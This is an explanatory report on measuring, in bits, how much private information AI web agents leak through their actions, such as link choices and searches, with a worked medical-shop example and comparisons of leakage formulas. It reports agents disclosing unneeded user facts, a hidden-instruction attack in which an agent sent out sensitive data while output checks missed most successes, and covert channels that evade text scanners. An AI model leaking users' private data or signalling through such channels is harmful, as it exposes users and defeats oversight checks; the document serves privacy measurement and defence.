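# Measuring how many bits an AI agent leaks through its behaviour

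## How an agent's behaviour reveals what it knows

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a search engine, to carry out tasks. People ask agents to compare products, book appointments, fill in forms and research medical or legal questions, and much of this work requires the agent to read private information first. That information then affects which pages the agent opens, which links it follows, what it searches for and how long it pauses between requests. Someone who can watch these actions may be able to infer the private information, even if the agent never writes it in a message.

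Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures information leaks in bits. Researchers developed it for ordinary programs and protocols, but its vocabulary applies to agents with little change. The secret is the private fact that the agent might leak. The observer is whoever sees some trace of the agent's behaviour and tries to infer the secret from it, and the observation is everything the observer sees in a session.

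### The agent loop

Most web agents run in a loop. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes some intermediate reasoning, issues a structured command to a tool, waits for the output, and uses it to decide on the next step. Agents built for research repeat this cycle many times. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent splits the user's question into smaller queries, sends them to a search service, extracts evidence from the results into notes, and judges whether it has enough or must search again. The agent can visit between 70 and 140 different web domains for a single question.

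Everything an agent reads stays in its context, the accumulated text that the model takes in at each step, even when the agent moves to another website. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one website from reading another website's protected data. The policy does not stop an agent from reading a page on one site and then using what it read when it acts on another site.

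*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union's membership list, and tells it not to disclose personal details to any other website. The agent's next task in the same session is to sign the user up for a local community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or through a general option that names no organisation. Either route completes the registration. If the agent registers through the union, the site's access log records the choice, which gives the site's operator good reason to think the user is a member. Nobody asked for that information and nothing on the page tricked the agent into giving it, yet agents in the study took the revealing option in 61.1% of the sessions in which they carried a secret.

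### Who sees the requests

Each time the agent opens a page or runs a search, a request leaves the user's machine or the agent's server and passes through systems that other people run. A website's operator sees which of its pages the agent requested, in what order and when. A search company receives the wording of the queries. Neither can see the agent's context, but both can infer something about it from these requests.

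An internet provider or an employer's firewall sees less of each page but more of the whole browsing session. Encryption hides the contents of pages and their full addresses, including any search terms, but it commonly leaves visible the domain names, their order, the timing of the traffic and the sizes of the transfers. A user who also encrypts domain lookups or uses a virtual private network hides more. From such traces, Jeong and colleagues recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. The agents they studied ran on the user's own equipment, which many people choose for privacy. Running the model locally removes one observer, the company that would otherwise host it, but it also puts all the browsing traffic on the user's own connection, where the provider can observe it.

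*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes four zones of trust: the agent's own context, the model provider's servers, the individual websites that hold the user's private data, and the wider internet. Any tool that can make web requests carries data from the agent's context towards the wider internet, and Trail of Bits writes that for such tools "side channels always exist".

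### Sending a secret and giving it away

Explicit exfiltration means sending the secret itself, plain or encoded, in a message, a form or a web address. Lan and colleagues tested an agent in 480 runs on web pages that contained hidden instructions. The agent sent out sensitive data with a probability of about 0.89, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The stolen data was in the outgoing requests, so a careful enough inspection of them could have found it.

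When an agent leaks a fact about the user through an indirect channel, its traffic contains no text stating that fact. The operator infers the union member's affiliation from which of the website's own options the agent chooses.

Security engineers divide indirect channels by intent. Anderson's *Side Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, defines a side channel as one that leaks information by accident, over a medium that nobody designed for communication, and a covert channel as one that leaks it deliberately. An agent that clicks the union's link because it looks relevant leaks through a side channel. If somebody had arranged for the agent to signal the user's affiliation by its choice of link, the same click would belong to a covert channel. The operator's log would look identical in both cases, and the leakage would be calculated the same way. Intent does affect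 how much can leak, because a deliberate sender can choose a code that uses every difference the observer can detect, while an accidental leak is limited by the agent's habits.

### From confinement to information flow

Lampson (1973) introduced the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else, which he called a service. The service might do its job perfectly and still pass the data to its owner. Unlike wrong results, which give the customer evidence for a complaint, a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He divided the channels for leaks into storage that the service can write and others can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are not intended to carry information. His example of a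 covert channel was the program's effect on the computer's load. By varying how much it computes and how often it reads from disk, a service can signal to another program that monitors the machine's performance. The channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code can transmit the message reliably however faint the effect.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because a confined program could then call no other program. It would be impractical for a web agent too, since the agent is useful because it makes requests. His other remedy was to have the system force the program's visible behaviour to match a specification set by the customer, by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk accesses. Because this could take a lot of computing resources, he added a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage,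 which was to limit the capacity of the covert channels. He had already roughly estimated that restricting the bill's format could cut its leakage to "a few bits or tens of bits". Such a limit on leakage is an early form of what is now called a leakage budget.

Lampson's leaks ran from a program to its owner. A web agent usually leaks to third parties whom neither the user nor the developer had in mind, so there may be no suspect program to confine. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning gave a more general definition, in which information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. She separated explicit flows, where a program copies a value or computes with it, from implicit flows, where the value only decides which instruction runs. Her example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", with b starting at something other than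 0. Anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment, because b then keeps its old value.

An agent's choice of link is an implicit flow in this sense, because the contents of the private file determine which branch the agent takes, and that branch is visible to the website. Denning excluded covert channels such as system load from her model, but *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, a follow-up she wrote with Peter Denning in 1977, named the confinement problem as an important application. A checker could prove from a program's text that its public results did not depend on confidential inputs. Nobody can do this for a large language model, whose branches are spread over billions of numerical weights, so finding out how an agent's behaviour depends on a secret requires running it with different secrets and observing what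 it does.

### Bits, priors and the channel matrix

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information as the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms, it is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A secret with eight equally likely values therefore holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight values to one.

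An observer seldom considers every value of a secret equally likely. The prior is the set of probabilities the observer gives to the values before seeing anything. How much an observation changes those probabilities depends on how strongly the agent's behaviour varies with the secret. The standard way to record this dependence is a channel matrix. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a table with one row for each value of the secret and one column for each possible observation. Each entry is the probability of that observation given that value. The entries in a row add up to 1 because the observer always sees exactly one of the possible observations.

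A small example shows how the pieces fit together. An agent has read a file recording which of eight medical conditions its user has. The observer is the operator of an online shop, who considers all eight equally likely, so the prior is 1/8 for each and the secret holds 3 bits. The agent visits a page of the shop with nine links: one for each condition, leading to products for people who have it, and a general link to the whole catalogue. Whichever condition is in the file, the agent follows the matching link with probability 0.6 and the general link with probability 0.4. It never follows a link for a condition the user does not have. The page resembles those that Shahriar and colleagues built for their tests, though the probabilities are round numbers chosen for convenience. Here is its channel matrix:

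| User's condition | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 | Link 6 | Link 7 | Link 8 | General link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
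| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The operator can work out what a click reveals by multiplying each entry by the prior of its row. The chance that the user has condition 3 and the agent follows link 3 is 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.075. No other condition could have produced that click, so an operator who sees it can be certain of condition 3. The chance that the user has condition 3 and the agent takes the general link is 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.05, and the same is true of the other seven conditions. An operator who sees the agent take the general link therefore still gives each condition a probability of 1/8.

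Each click on this page reveals either everything or nothing, which is unusual. More often, an observation changes the probabilities of the secret's possible values. In one of McIver and colleagues' examples, a secret has three equally likely values. A certain output always appears under the first, never under the second and half the time under the third. An observer who sees that output gives the three values probabilities of 2/3, 0 and 1/3.

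The matrix and the prior can change separately. The matrix is specific to the agent, the task and the page, while the prior depends on the observer. For example, an operator whose customers mostly have condition 2 would use a different prior with the same matrix.

### Why a yes-or-no test is not enough

A common safeguard scans outgoing text for private information, such as the name of the condition or a passage from the file. It can easily miss a leak on the shop page. If the shop addresses its links by catalogue number, the agent's request contains a number that the shop supplied, and any visitor who clicked the same link would send the same number. A scanner with a list matching catalogue numbers to conditions would catch this leak, but someone would need to compile a list for every page the agent might visit. The scanner would also miss the equivalent of Denning's skipped assignment.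 If the agent visits the shop only when the file lists a condition, not visiting is evidence that the file lists none, but it produces no outgoing text to scan.

A single request cannot show whether an agent is leaking information. An agent that always followed link 3, whatever the file contained, could produce the same log for one session as the agent in the example, but the operator would learn nothing about the file from it. The two agents can be distinguished only by comparing the rows of the matrix.

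Computer security has a yes-or-no standard that makes this comparison, called noninterference. It requires that what the observer sees be independent of the secret, so all the rows of a channel matrix must be identical. The shop agent fails this standard, and so would many agents doing what their users want. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), points out that ordinary software often cannot meet it either. A password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possible password. An election has to publish its tally, which depends on the secret votes. Noninterference does not distinguish between a checker that rejects one wrong guess and one that prints the password on the screen, since both fail.

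Measuring the leak in bits distinguishes these cases. Smith gives the example of a program that takes a secret 32-bit number and outputs its last five bits. Intuitively, it leaks 5 of the 32 bits, leaving an observer with 2²⁷ possibilities, about 134 million. Five bits would be more than enough to identify which of eight conditions a shopper has, so a figure in bits means little unless we know the size of the secret. Smith also insists that the figure should help bound the actual threat, such as the chance that an observer guesses the secret on the first try. This requirement is hard to meet because several formulas can reduce a channel matrix to one number, and they can give different answers about which of two systems leaks more.

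## Naming the secret, the observer and the baseline

Before computing leakage from a channel matrix, a tester must choose which values of the secret to list in its rows and whose observations to list in its columns. Two testers studying the same agent can report very different leakage just because they chose different rows or columns.

### The secret and its possible values

A single attribute, such as the user's occupation, is the easiest secret to measure because a tester can list its possible values. Shahriar and colleagues fixed such a list for every secret they tested. For occupation, it contained clinicians, developers and educators. The list can be public, since the private fact is which entry applies to the user. They also excluded any fact the website's operator could already learn from other information, such as the site's own cookies. If a shop can tell a customer's medical condition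 from their order history, an agent's click cannot leak it to that shop.

The list should cover everything the observer thinks possible. In the earlier example, the shop operator knew that the user had one of eight conditions and learned nothing from a click on the general link. Suppose instead that the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the user has none of them, and that an agent whose file lists no condition always takes the general link. A click on that link now raises the probability that the user has no condition from 50% to about 71%, because agents click it more often for these users than for the others.

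The prior also affects the result. With eight equally likely conditions, the operator has a 12.5% chance of guessing the right one before the visit. The agent's click raises this to 65% on average, because it identifies the condition 60% of the time and reveals nothing otherwise. If half of the shop's customers have condition 2, the operator starts at 50% and ends at 80%, even though the agent behaves the same way. A tester can take the prior from population statistics or the observer's own records, or assume that all values are equally likely, but should state which.

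A profile combines several attributes, so the number of possible profiles multiplies with each one added. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible profiles, or 10 bits if all are equally likely. Testers cannot always measure each attribute separately and add up the results. If one click reveals two related facts, such as the user's age group and whether they have retired, adding would count the shared information twice.

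There are far too many possible prompts and documents to list. One option is to choose a sample of, say, 100 prompts and measure how well the observer can tell which of them the user typed. The measured leak is then at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however much information a real prompt contains. The result also depends on the sample, since prompts on unrelated topics are easier to tell apart than 100 versions of the same question. Another option is to divide the private material into pieces. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used units such as a stored record, a snippet or a single field, and counted how many of them an observer could recover. This makes long documents manageable, but a snippet containing a greeting counts as much as one containing a diagnosis.

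### The observer

Observers differ in what they see, what they already know and whether they can change the pages the agent visits.

| Observer | What they see | What they may already know | Whether they shape the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of one website | Requests to that site, their order and timing, and anything the agent types there | Cookies, account details, past orders | Yes, they choose which links to offer |
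| Operators who share logs | The same for every participating site, linked by an account, internet address or tracking cookie | Profiles built from earlier visits | Yes, each on their own site |
| Network provider | Domain names (unless hidden), and the timing and size of transfers | The subscriber's identity and past traffic | Usually not |
| Search engine | The wording and timing of queries, and often which results the agent opens | Past searches, account details | Yes, it selects and orders the results |
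| Cloud model provider | Everything the agent passes to the model, and the model's replies | Account details, stored conversations | Usually not |

To interpret a click, an operator needs to know how the agent behaves. *FP-Agent* (2026) examined whether websites can distinguish seven browsing agents by the technical details of their browsers and how they interact with pages. An operator who recognises the agent can use a channel matrix for that agent rather than one averaged over all visitors.

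Visits to different sites reveal more when someone can link them. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* lists analytics systems among the outside parties that can see an agent's queries, clicks and page visits. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* reports that the browser assistants Sider and TinaMind sent users' prompts and internet addresses to Google Analytics, which made it possible to track those users across sites. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight browser agents and found that such agents can disable or misconfigure protections such as tracker blocking.

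The model provider receives the secret in plain text as soon as the agent reads it. A leakage figure for the shop therefore does not measure what the provider knows.

A leakage figure measured on one page applies only to that page. For example, if the page had only the general link, the shop's operator would learn nothing from the agent's choice of link. *GapLeak* (2026) found that manipulated guidance on a website could induce agents to disclose information they had gathered elsewhere. To cover an operator who designs pages to induce such disclosures, a tester has to look for the most revealing page, since a typical one would understate the risk.

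### What the task requires

A pharmacy has to learn which drug the user is ordering. If the drug treats only two of the eight conditions, the order cuts the possibilities from eight to two and so reveals 2 of the 3 bits, whichever agent places it. The pharmacy does not need to know which of the two conditions the user has, so the agent is responsible only for the last bit.

Researchers commonly use one of two principles to separate required from unrequired disclosure. One is data minimisation, under which an agent may use sensitive information only when the task needs it. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against this principle with 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab (a site where programmers collaborate). For each task, the agent received a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed facts it needed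 with sensitive facts it did not. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. A language model then checked the text of every action for the unneeded facts.

Agents built on three GPT-4 models leaked in 25% to 46% of tasks, while those built on Llama and Claude models leaked in 10% to 12%. Adding privacy instructions and worked examples reduced the GPT-4 range to between 8.5% and 18%. A model's answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict its behaviour in the tasks. GPT-4o scored 91.5% when asked whether sharing the sensitive facts would be acceptable but withheld them in only 63.8% of tasks, a gap that the Llama models did not show.

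Most leaks came from tasks that involved writing. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that required a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that required adding a product to a wishlist. This may be partly because the judge missed leaks made through clicks. In the command format that most of these agents use, a click contains only the number of an element on the page, so a revealing choice of link leaves no text to flag.

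The other principle is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, it may be fine for an agent to mention a hospital appointment to the user's family but wrong to mention it to a colleague, even if both ask about the same afternoon. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested this by giving each scenario a recipient, a list of items the agent must share and a list of items it must not. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios that make agents fail, and they caution that the rates are suitable for ranking agents, not for estimating everyday leakage.

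Later results vary widely. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 tasks and found leaks in 32.5% to 94.4% of them, depending on the agent. But they had kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. *AskWearables* (2026) tested assistants with access to data from wearable devices and found that three frontier models leaked in at most 1 of 20 runs under any condition. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this difference.

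The choice of privacy principle also affects the leak rate. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), an automatic audit of agents' actions reduced the average leak rate from 46.8% to 26.5% when it looked for personal identifiers, to 19.7% when it applied data minimisation, and to 17.8% when it applied contextual integrity.

### Oversharing through text and through actions

Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLAGE*, extended the search for unrequired disclosure to clicks and scrolling. They classified each disclosure by its channel (typed content or behaviour) and by its directness (explicit if the action names the fact, implicit if it only allows someone to infer it). Their running example is an agent that shops for glucose test strips for a user who is recently divorced:

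| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Searches for strips "for recently divorced women" | Searches for products for a single mother |
| Behaviour | Clicks a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | Scrolls through a section for single mothers |

The study used 180 shopping tasks, split evenly between the live Amazon and eBay sites. For each task, Roh and colleagues invented a user with ten attributes and sorted these by hand into those the task needed and those it did not. They ran every task with two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. They assumed an observer who could record the agent's actions but not alter the site. Removing the unneeded attributes beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points, which supports their judgement that the tasks did not require them.

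Their headline finding is that agents overshare five times as much through behaviour as through content. The figure comes from explicit disclosures by GPT-4o with Browser-Use on Amazon, with 905 through behaviour and 182 through content. With AutoGen on eBay, the ratio was about seven to one, but with Browser-Use on eBay there were fewer disclosures through behaviour (28) than through content (58). The same was true of implicit disclosures on Amazon, with 45 through behaviour and 325 through content. Explicit and implicit disclosures together for GPT-4o with Browser-Use on Amazon total 950 through behaviour and 507 through content, a ratio of just under two. Checking only typed text would still miss more than half of these disclosures, but the size of the gap depends on the site, the framework and the type of disclosure.

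### The baseline

These counts include actions the agent might have taken anyway. An agent may pick Bluetooth headphones for a user who prefers Bluetooth because most of the headphones on sale have it. The judge in the study knew the user's attributes and could spot the match, but a website operator who saw the same click might learn nothing from it. To tell whether the secret affected the choice, a tester needs a baseline, which is how the agent behaves on the same page and task when it holds no secret.

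Without a baseline, a fixed preference can look like a leak. Suppose an agent follows link 3 on the shop page in 60% of sessions, whatever the user's file contains, because it favours that product's description. A tester who tried only users with condition 3 would record a match in 60% of sessions, the same rate as in the earlier example. In baseline sessions with no file, the agent would still follow link 3 60% of the time, which would show that the file made no difference. Shahriar and colleagues ran baseline sessions of this kind and also gave the agent each possible secret in turn.

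An agent can depart from the baseline without leaking the secret. It might become cautious after reading any medical file and always take the general link. The operator might then suspect the agent had read such a file, but could not tell which condition it listed. Measuring leakage of the condition requires comparing sessions whose files list different conditions. The session without a file becomes an extra row of the matrix if the observer does not know whether a file exists.

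### What the agent reads and what gets out

An agent may have access to a secret and never read it, or read it and reveal nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore measured internal exposure (the private units a system selects for its own use) separately from external leakage (the units an outsider can recover from its output). They sent each system 30 queries designed to extract private material. In every trial, agents with a store of past records leaked everything they had retrieved. A document-retrieval system running GPT-4o leaked something in 80% of trials but never everything.

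More exposure did not always mean more complete leakage. When the same retrieval system ran on another model, MiniMax-M2.5, and retrieved four documents at a time, it leaked something in every trial but the full set in fewer than 6%. Counting what an agent has read can therefore overstate the leak. Searching the output for exact matches missed private information in 12 of 200 outputs checked by hand, so that method can understate the leak. The high rates also depended on attack wording designed to extract data. Without it, the tool-using system leaked in at most 6.7% of trials.

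In 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes jointly tested whether agents leak data when there is no attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds and welcoming new employees. In one, the agent had to send another company a meeting summary without passing on an internal note about suing that company. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. A language model judged each run against yes-or-no criteria, using both tool calls and messages.

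The agents met 80% to 100% of the individual safety criteria, depending on the model and test environment, but only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were entirely correct and safe. On the six tasks designed in Singapore, that rate was 58.3% for one model in Singapore's environment and 35.0% for the same model in Korea's.

The safety scores exclude criteria that a run never tested. For example, if an agent sent no email, the judge marked questions about the email's contents as not applicable. These exclusions reached 19.1% of the safety criteria for one model. Baek and colleagues report the exclusions so that an agent does not look safe just because it did little. They also dropped runs that did not finish within a set limit.

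For indirect channels, however, the measurement should also count sessions in which the agent does nothing, in a separate column, because not visiting the shop can itself be evidence about the file. The evaluation describes two tasks in detail, and the criteria printed for them also concern the contents and recipients of messages, invitations and attachments, so they would not capture what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of link.

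### A specification for the online shop

The following choices define the measurement for the shop page with nine links. Changing any of them could change the number of bits.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Secret | Which one of eight medical conditions the user's file lists |
| Prior | Probability 1/8 for each condition |
| Observer | The shop's operator, who knows how the agent behaves, leaves the page unchanged and has no access to other sites' logs |
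| Observation | Which of the nine links the agent follows in one session, ignoring timing; the agent always visits the page |
| Required disclosure | None, because the general link also completes the task |
| Baseline | The same page and task with no file to read |
| Comparison | Repeated sessions with each of the eight conditions in the file |

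## Choosing a measure of leakage

After fixing the secret, the observer and the prior, a tester still has to choose a formula to turn the channel matrix into a number of bits. The formulas in use rest on different assumptions about the observer's goal, so for the same clicks on the same shop page they give 1.8, 2.38 or 0.12 bits, each correct under its own assumptions.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the secret. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. If a secret X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

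H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where Σ means adding up over all the values. For eight equally likely conditions this comes to 3 bits. After the agent's click, the tester works out the entropy that remains for each possible observation and averages these figures, giving more weight to observations that occur more often. If H(X|Y) stands for that average, the mutual information is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

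In the shop example, 60% of sessions identify the condition and leave no uncertainty, while the other 40% leave all 3 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 bits, so the mutual information is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 bits.

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, interpret entropy by imagining an observer who can ask whether the secret belongs to a given set. An observer who halves the list of eight conditions with each question needs three questions before the visit and an average of 1.2 after it, so the click saves an average of 1.8 questions.

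A shop operator cannot put such questions to the user's file, and is more likely to make one guess and act on it, for example by choosing which advertisement to show. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), mutual information fits this case poorly because Shannon used it to find how much a channel can carry reliably over very many uses. Someone watching a leak usually sees only one output, or a few.

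### Smith's two programs

Smith devised two programs to show how poorly mutual information can reflect the risk of a correct guess. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) works through them for a 64-bit secret whose values are all equally likely. The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and the number 1 otherwise. The nine-bit program always outputs the last nine bits of the secret.

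| | All-or-nothing program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole secret in one try | Just over 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The all-or-nothing program reveals all 64 bits in one run out of eight, which contributes 8 bits to the average. The other runs only rule out the multiples of 8, which adds about 0.17 bits. By mutual information, the nine-bit program is therefore slightly worse. But an observer trying to guess the secret is about 4.5 quadrillion times more likely to succeed against the all-or-nothing program than against the nine-bit one.

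The choice of measure matters for anyone who makes a safety claim in bits. Suppose a developer says that an agent holding a 64-bit access key leaks at most nine bits of it per session, measured by mutual information. That claim would be true even if the agent posted the entire key in one session out of eight.

Mutual information puts an upper limit on the chance of a correct guess, by a standard result called Fano's inequality. For nine bits leaked out of 64, the limit is about 16%. Nobody can tighten the inequality much in general, because the all-or-nothing program nearly reaches it. For that program, the limit is about 14% and the true success rate is 12.5%. A developer who wants to promise that the chance is below one in a million needs a different measure.

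*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) objects that Smith's ranking depends on the prior. If the observer already knows that the secret is not divisible by 8, the all-or-nothing program always outputs 1 and leaks nothing, while the nine-bit program still narrows the possibilities. The objection is correct, and it is a reason to state the prior or to use a measure that holds for every prior. It does not make mutual information a better guide to the risk when all values are equally likely.

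### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's own solution was to start from the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try, which he called its vulnerability. Before the observation, this is the probability of the likeliest value:

V(X) = max p(x).

Afterwards, the observer picks the likeliest value given what they saw. Averaged over all observations, their chance of being right is

V(X|Y) = Σ max p(x) p(y|x),

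where p(y|x) is the entry in the channel matrix for secret x and observation y. The tester multiplies each entry by the prior for its row, takes the largest result in each column and adds these up. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement, log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)).

On the shop page, the largest result is 0.075 in each of the eight columns for specific links and 0.05 in the column for the general link. These nine values add up to 0.65, the 65% chance given earlier, which is 5.2 times the 12.5% the operator started with. Min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂ 5.2, or about 2.38 bits. Each bit of leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess, so the final chance can be calculated from the starting chance and the number of bits. The measure gives about 61 bits for Smith's all-or-nothing program and 9 for the nine-bit program, which matches how much each program helps someone who has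 only one guess.

Min-entropy leakage depends on the prior. For the operator where half the customers have condition 2, the chance of a correct guess rises from 50% to 80%, so min-entropy leakage is only 0.68 bits. Mutual information is 1.44 bits if the other seven conditions are equally common among the remaining customers. Min-entropy leakage can therefore be higher or lower than mutual information, depending on the operator.

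One number also cannot capture every kind of attack. Smith compared the all-or-nothing program with one that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. Both leak about 61 bits by his measure and give the observer roughly a one-in-eight chance on the first try. An observer allowed eight tries would always succeed against the second program, but the extra tries would add almost nothing against the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess triggers an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the observer can guess only when they know the answer.

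Low min-entropy leakage in one session is also a poor guide to how much an observer could learn over many, which Smith raised as an open concern. Take a password with 1,024 equally likely values. Testing one guess doubles the observer's chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024, so the min-entropy leakage is one bit. Learning whether the password is in the top half of the list also leaks one bit. But ten single guesses raise the chance to only 11 in 1,024, while ten well-chosen halvings identify the password. Mutual information is the better guide here, since it gives about 0.011 bits for the single guess and a full bit for the halving.

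### Scoring guesses by their value

Many observers do not want the whole secret. A shop operator might care only about whether the user has condition 3, perhaps because it carries a stigma and the information would sell. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, extended Smith's measure to cover such cases. The tester lists the guesses an observer might make and writes a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value to the observer of making guess w when the secret is x. The observer's best expected gain before the observation is

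V_g(X) = max Σ p(x) g(w, x),

where the maximum is over the guesses w. The tester then calculates the best expected gain after each observation, averages as before, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The result is called g-leakage. If the only guesses are the values of the secret, and a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can reward an observer for guessing part of the secret, for coming close or for succeeding within several tries.

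The operator interested in condition 3 can guess "yes" or "no", and either guess is worth 1 if correct. Before seeing the click, the operator guesses "no" and is right 87.5% of the time. After seeing it, the operator is certain in 60% of sessions and right 87.5% of the time in the rest, which makes 95% overall. The g-leakage is log₂(0.95 / 0.875), or about 0.12 bits, even though the agent has exposed 60% of the users who have the condition.

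The number is small because there was little to leak. A yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with a probability of one in eight has an entropy of only 0.54 bits, and removing all doubt about the answer would produce a g-leakage of 0.19 bits. Suppose a different agent follows link 3 whenever the file lists condition 3 and takes the general link for everybody else. Its mutual information is 0.54 bits and its min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, both well below the figures for the original shop agent, but it exposes every user with condition 3. This agent would meet a limit of one bit on the whole secret, although the original would exceed it. For a condition that affects one person in a thousand, an agent could expose everyone who has it while leaking about 0.011 bits of mutual information.

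A ratio can also obscure the scale of the harm. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues gave the example of a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. This multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the entire database by 2¹⁰, but the chance remains negligible. An observer who needs only one password, no matter whose, also improves their chance by a factor of 2¹⁰, from about 0.001 to certainty. Both leaks are 10 bits when measured by the ratio. Subtracting the earlier chance from the later one distinguishes them, giving almost zero for the whole database and about 0.999 for a single password.

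Subtraction also works when the gain is measured in money. Suppose an insurer buys the shop's log. It gains $1,000 by refusing an applicant with condition 3 and loses $500 by refusing anyone else. Without the log, the insurer accepts everyone, because refusing them all would lose money on average. With the log, it refuses the 7.5% of applicants whose agent followed link 3 and gains $75 per applicant, averaged over all applicants. The ratio of the two gains is undefined because the gain without the log is zero.

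Using g-leakage is difficult because the tester has to know what the observer values. The yes-or-no operator and the insurer care about the same condition but need different gain functions.

### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, assume that a system's designer usually does not know what the observer wants to learn. They consider every fact U that is statistically related to the secret, such as the clinic the user attends or the drugs they take. For each U, they divide the observer's chance of guessing it correctly with the observation by the chance without it. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such ratio.

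There are infinitely many such facts, but Issa and colleagues prove that the answer has a simple form:

L(X→Y) = log₂ Σ max p(y|x).

To compute maximal leakage, the tester adds up the largest entry in each column of the channel matrix and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. For the shop page, the sum is 8 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 5.2, so maximal leakage is about 2.38 bits. The prior matters only in that the tester leaves out any row the observer considers impossible. When every row is possible, maximal leakage equals the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, which occurs when the values are equally likely. This is why the two measures agree on the shop example.

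No fact can exceed this figure, as looking at one column at a time shows. If all eight conditions led to link 3 in 60% of sessions, as condition 3 does, a click on link 3 would be uninformative. The probability of a click on link 3 followed by a correct guess would then be 0.6 times the operator's blind chance. In the real matrix the other entries in the column are smaller, so this probability cannot be higher. Adding up the limits for all the columns gives an overall chance of a correct guess of at most 5.2 times the blind chance.

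This supports a guarantee that a designer can explain. If the operator has a 5% chance of guessing which clinic the user attends, the click can raise that chance to at most 26%, provided that the agent's choice depends on the clinic only through the condition. Issa and colleagues show that the limit stays the same if the observer decides what to guess after seeing the click, needs only an approximate answer or can make several guesses. Similarly, Alvim and colleagues' work on gain functions shows that maximal leakage is an upper limit on g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

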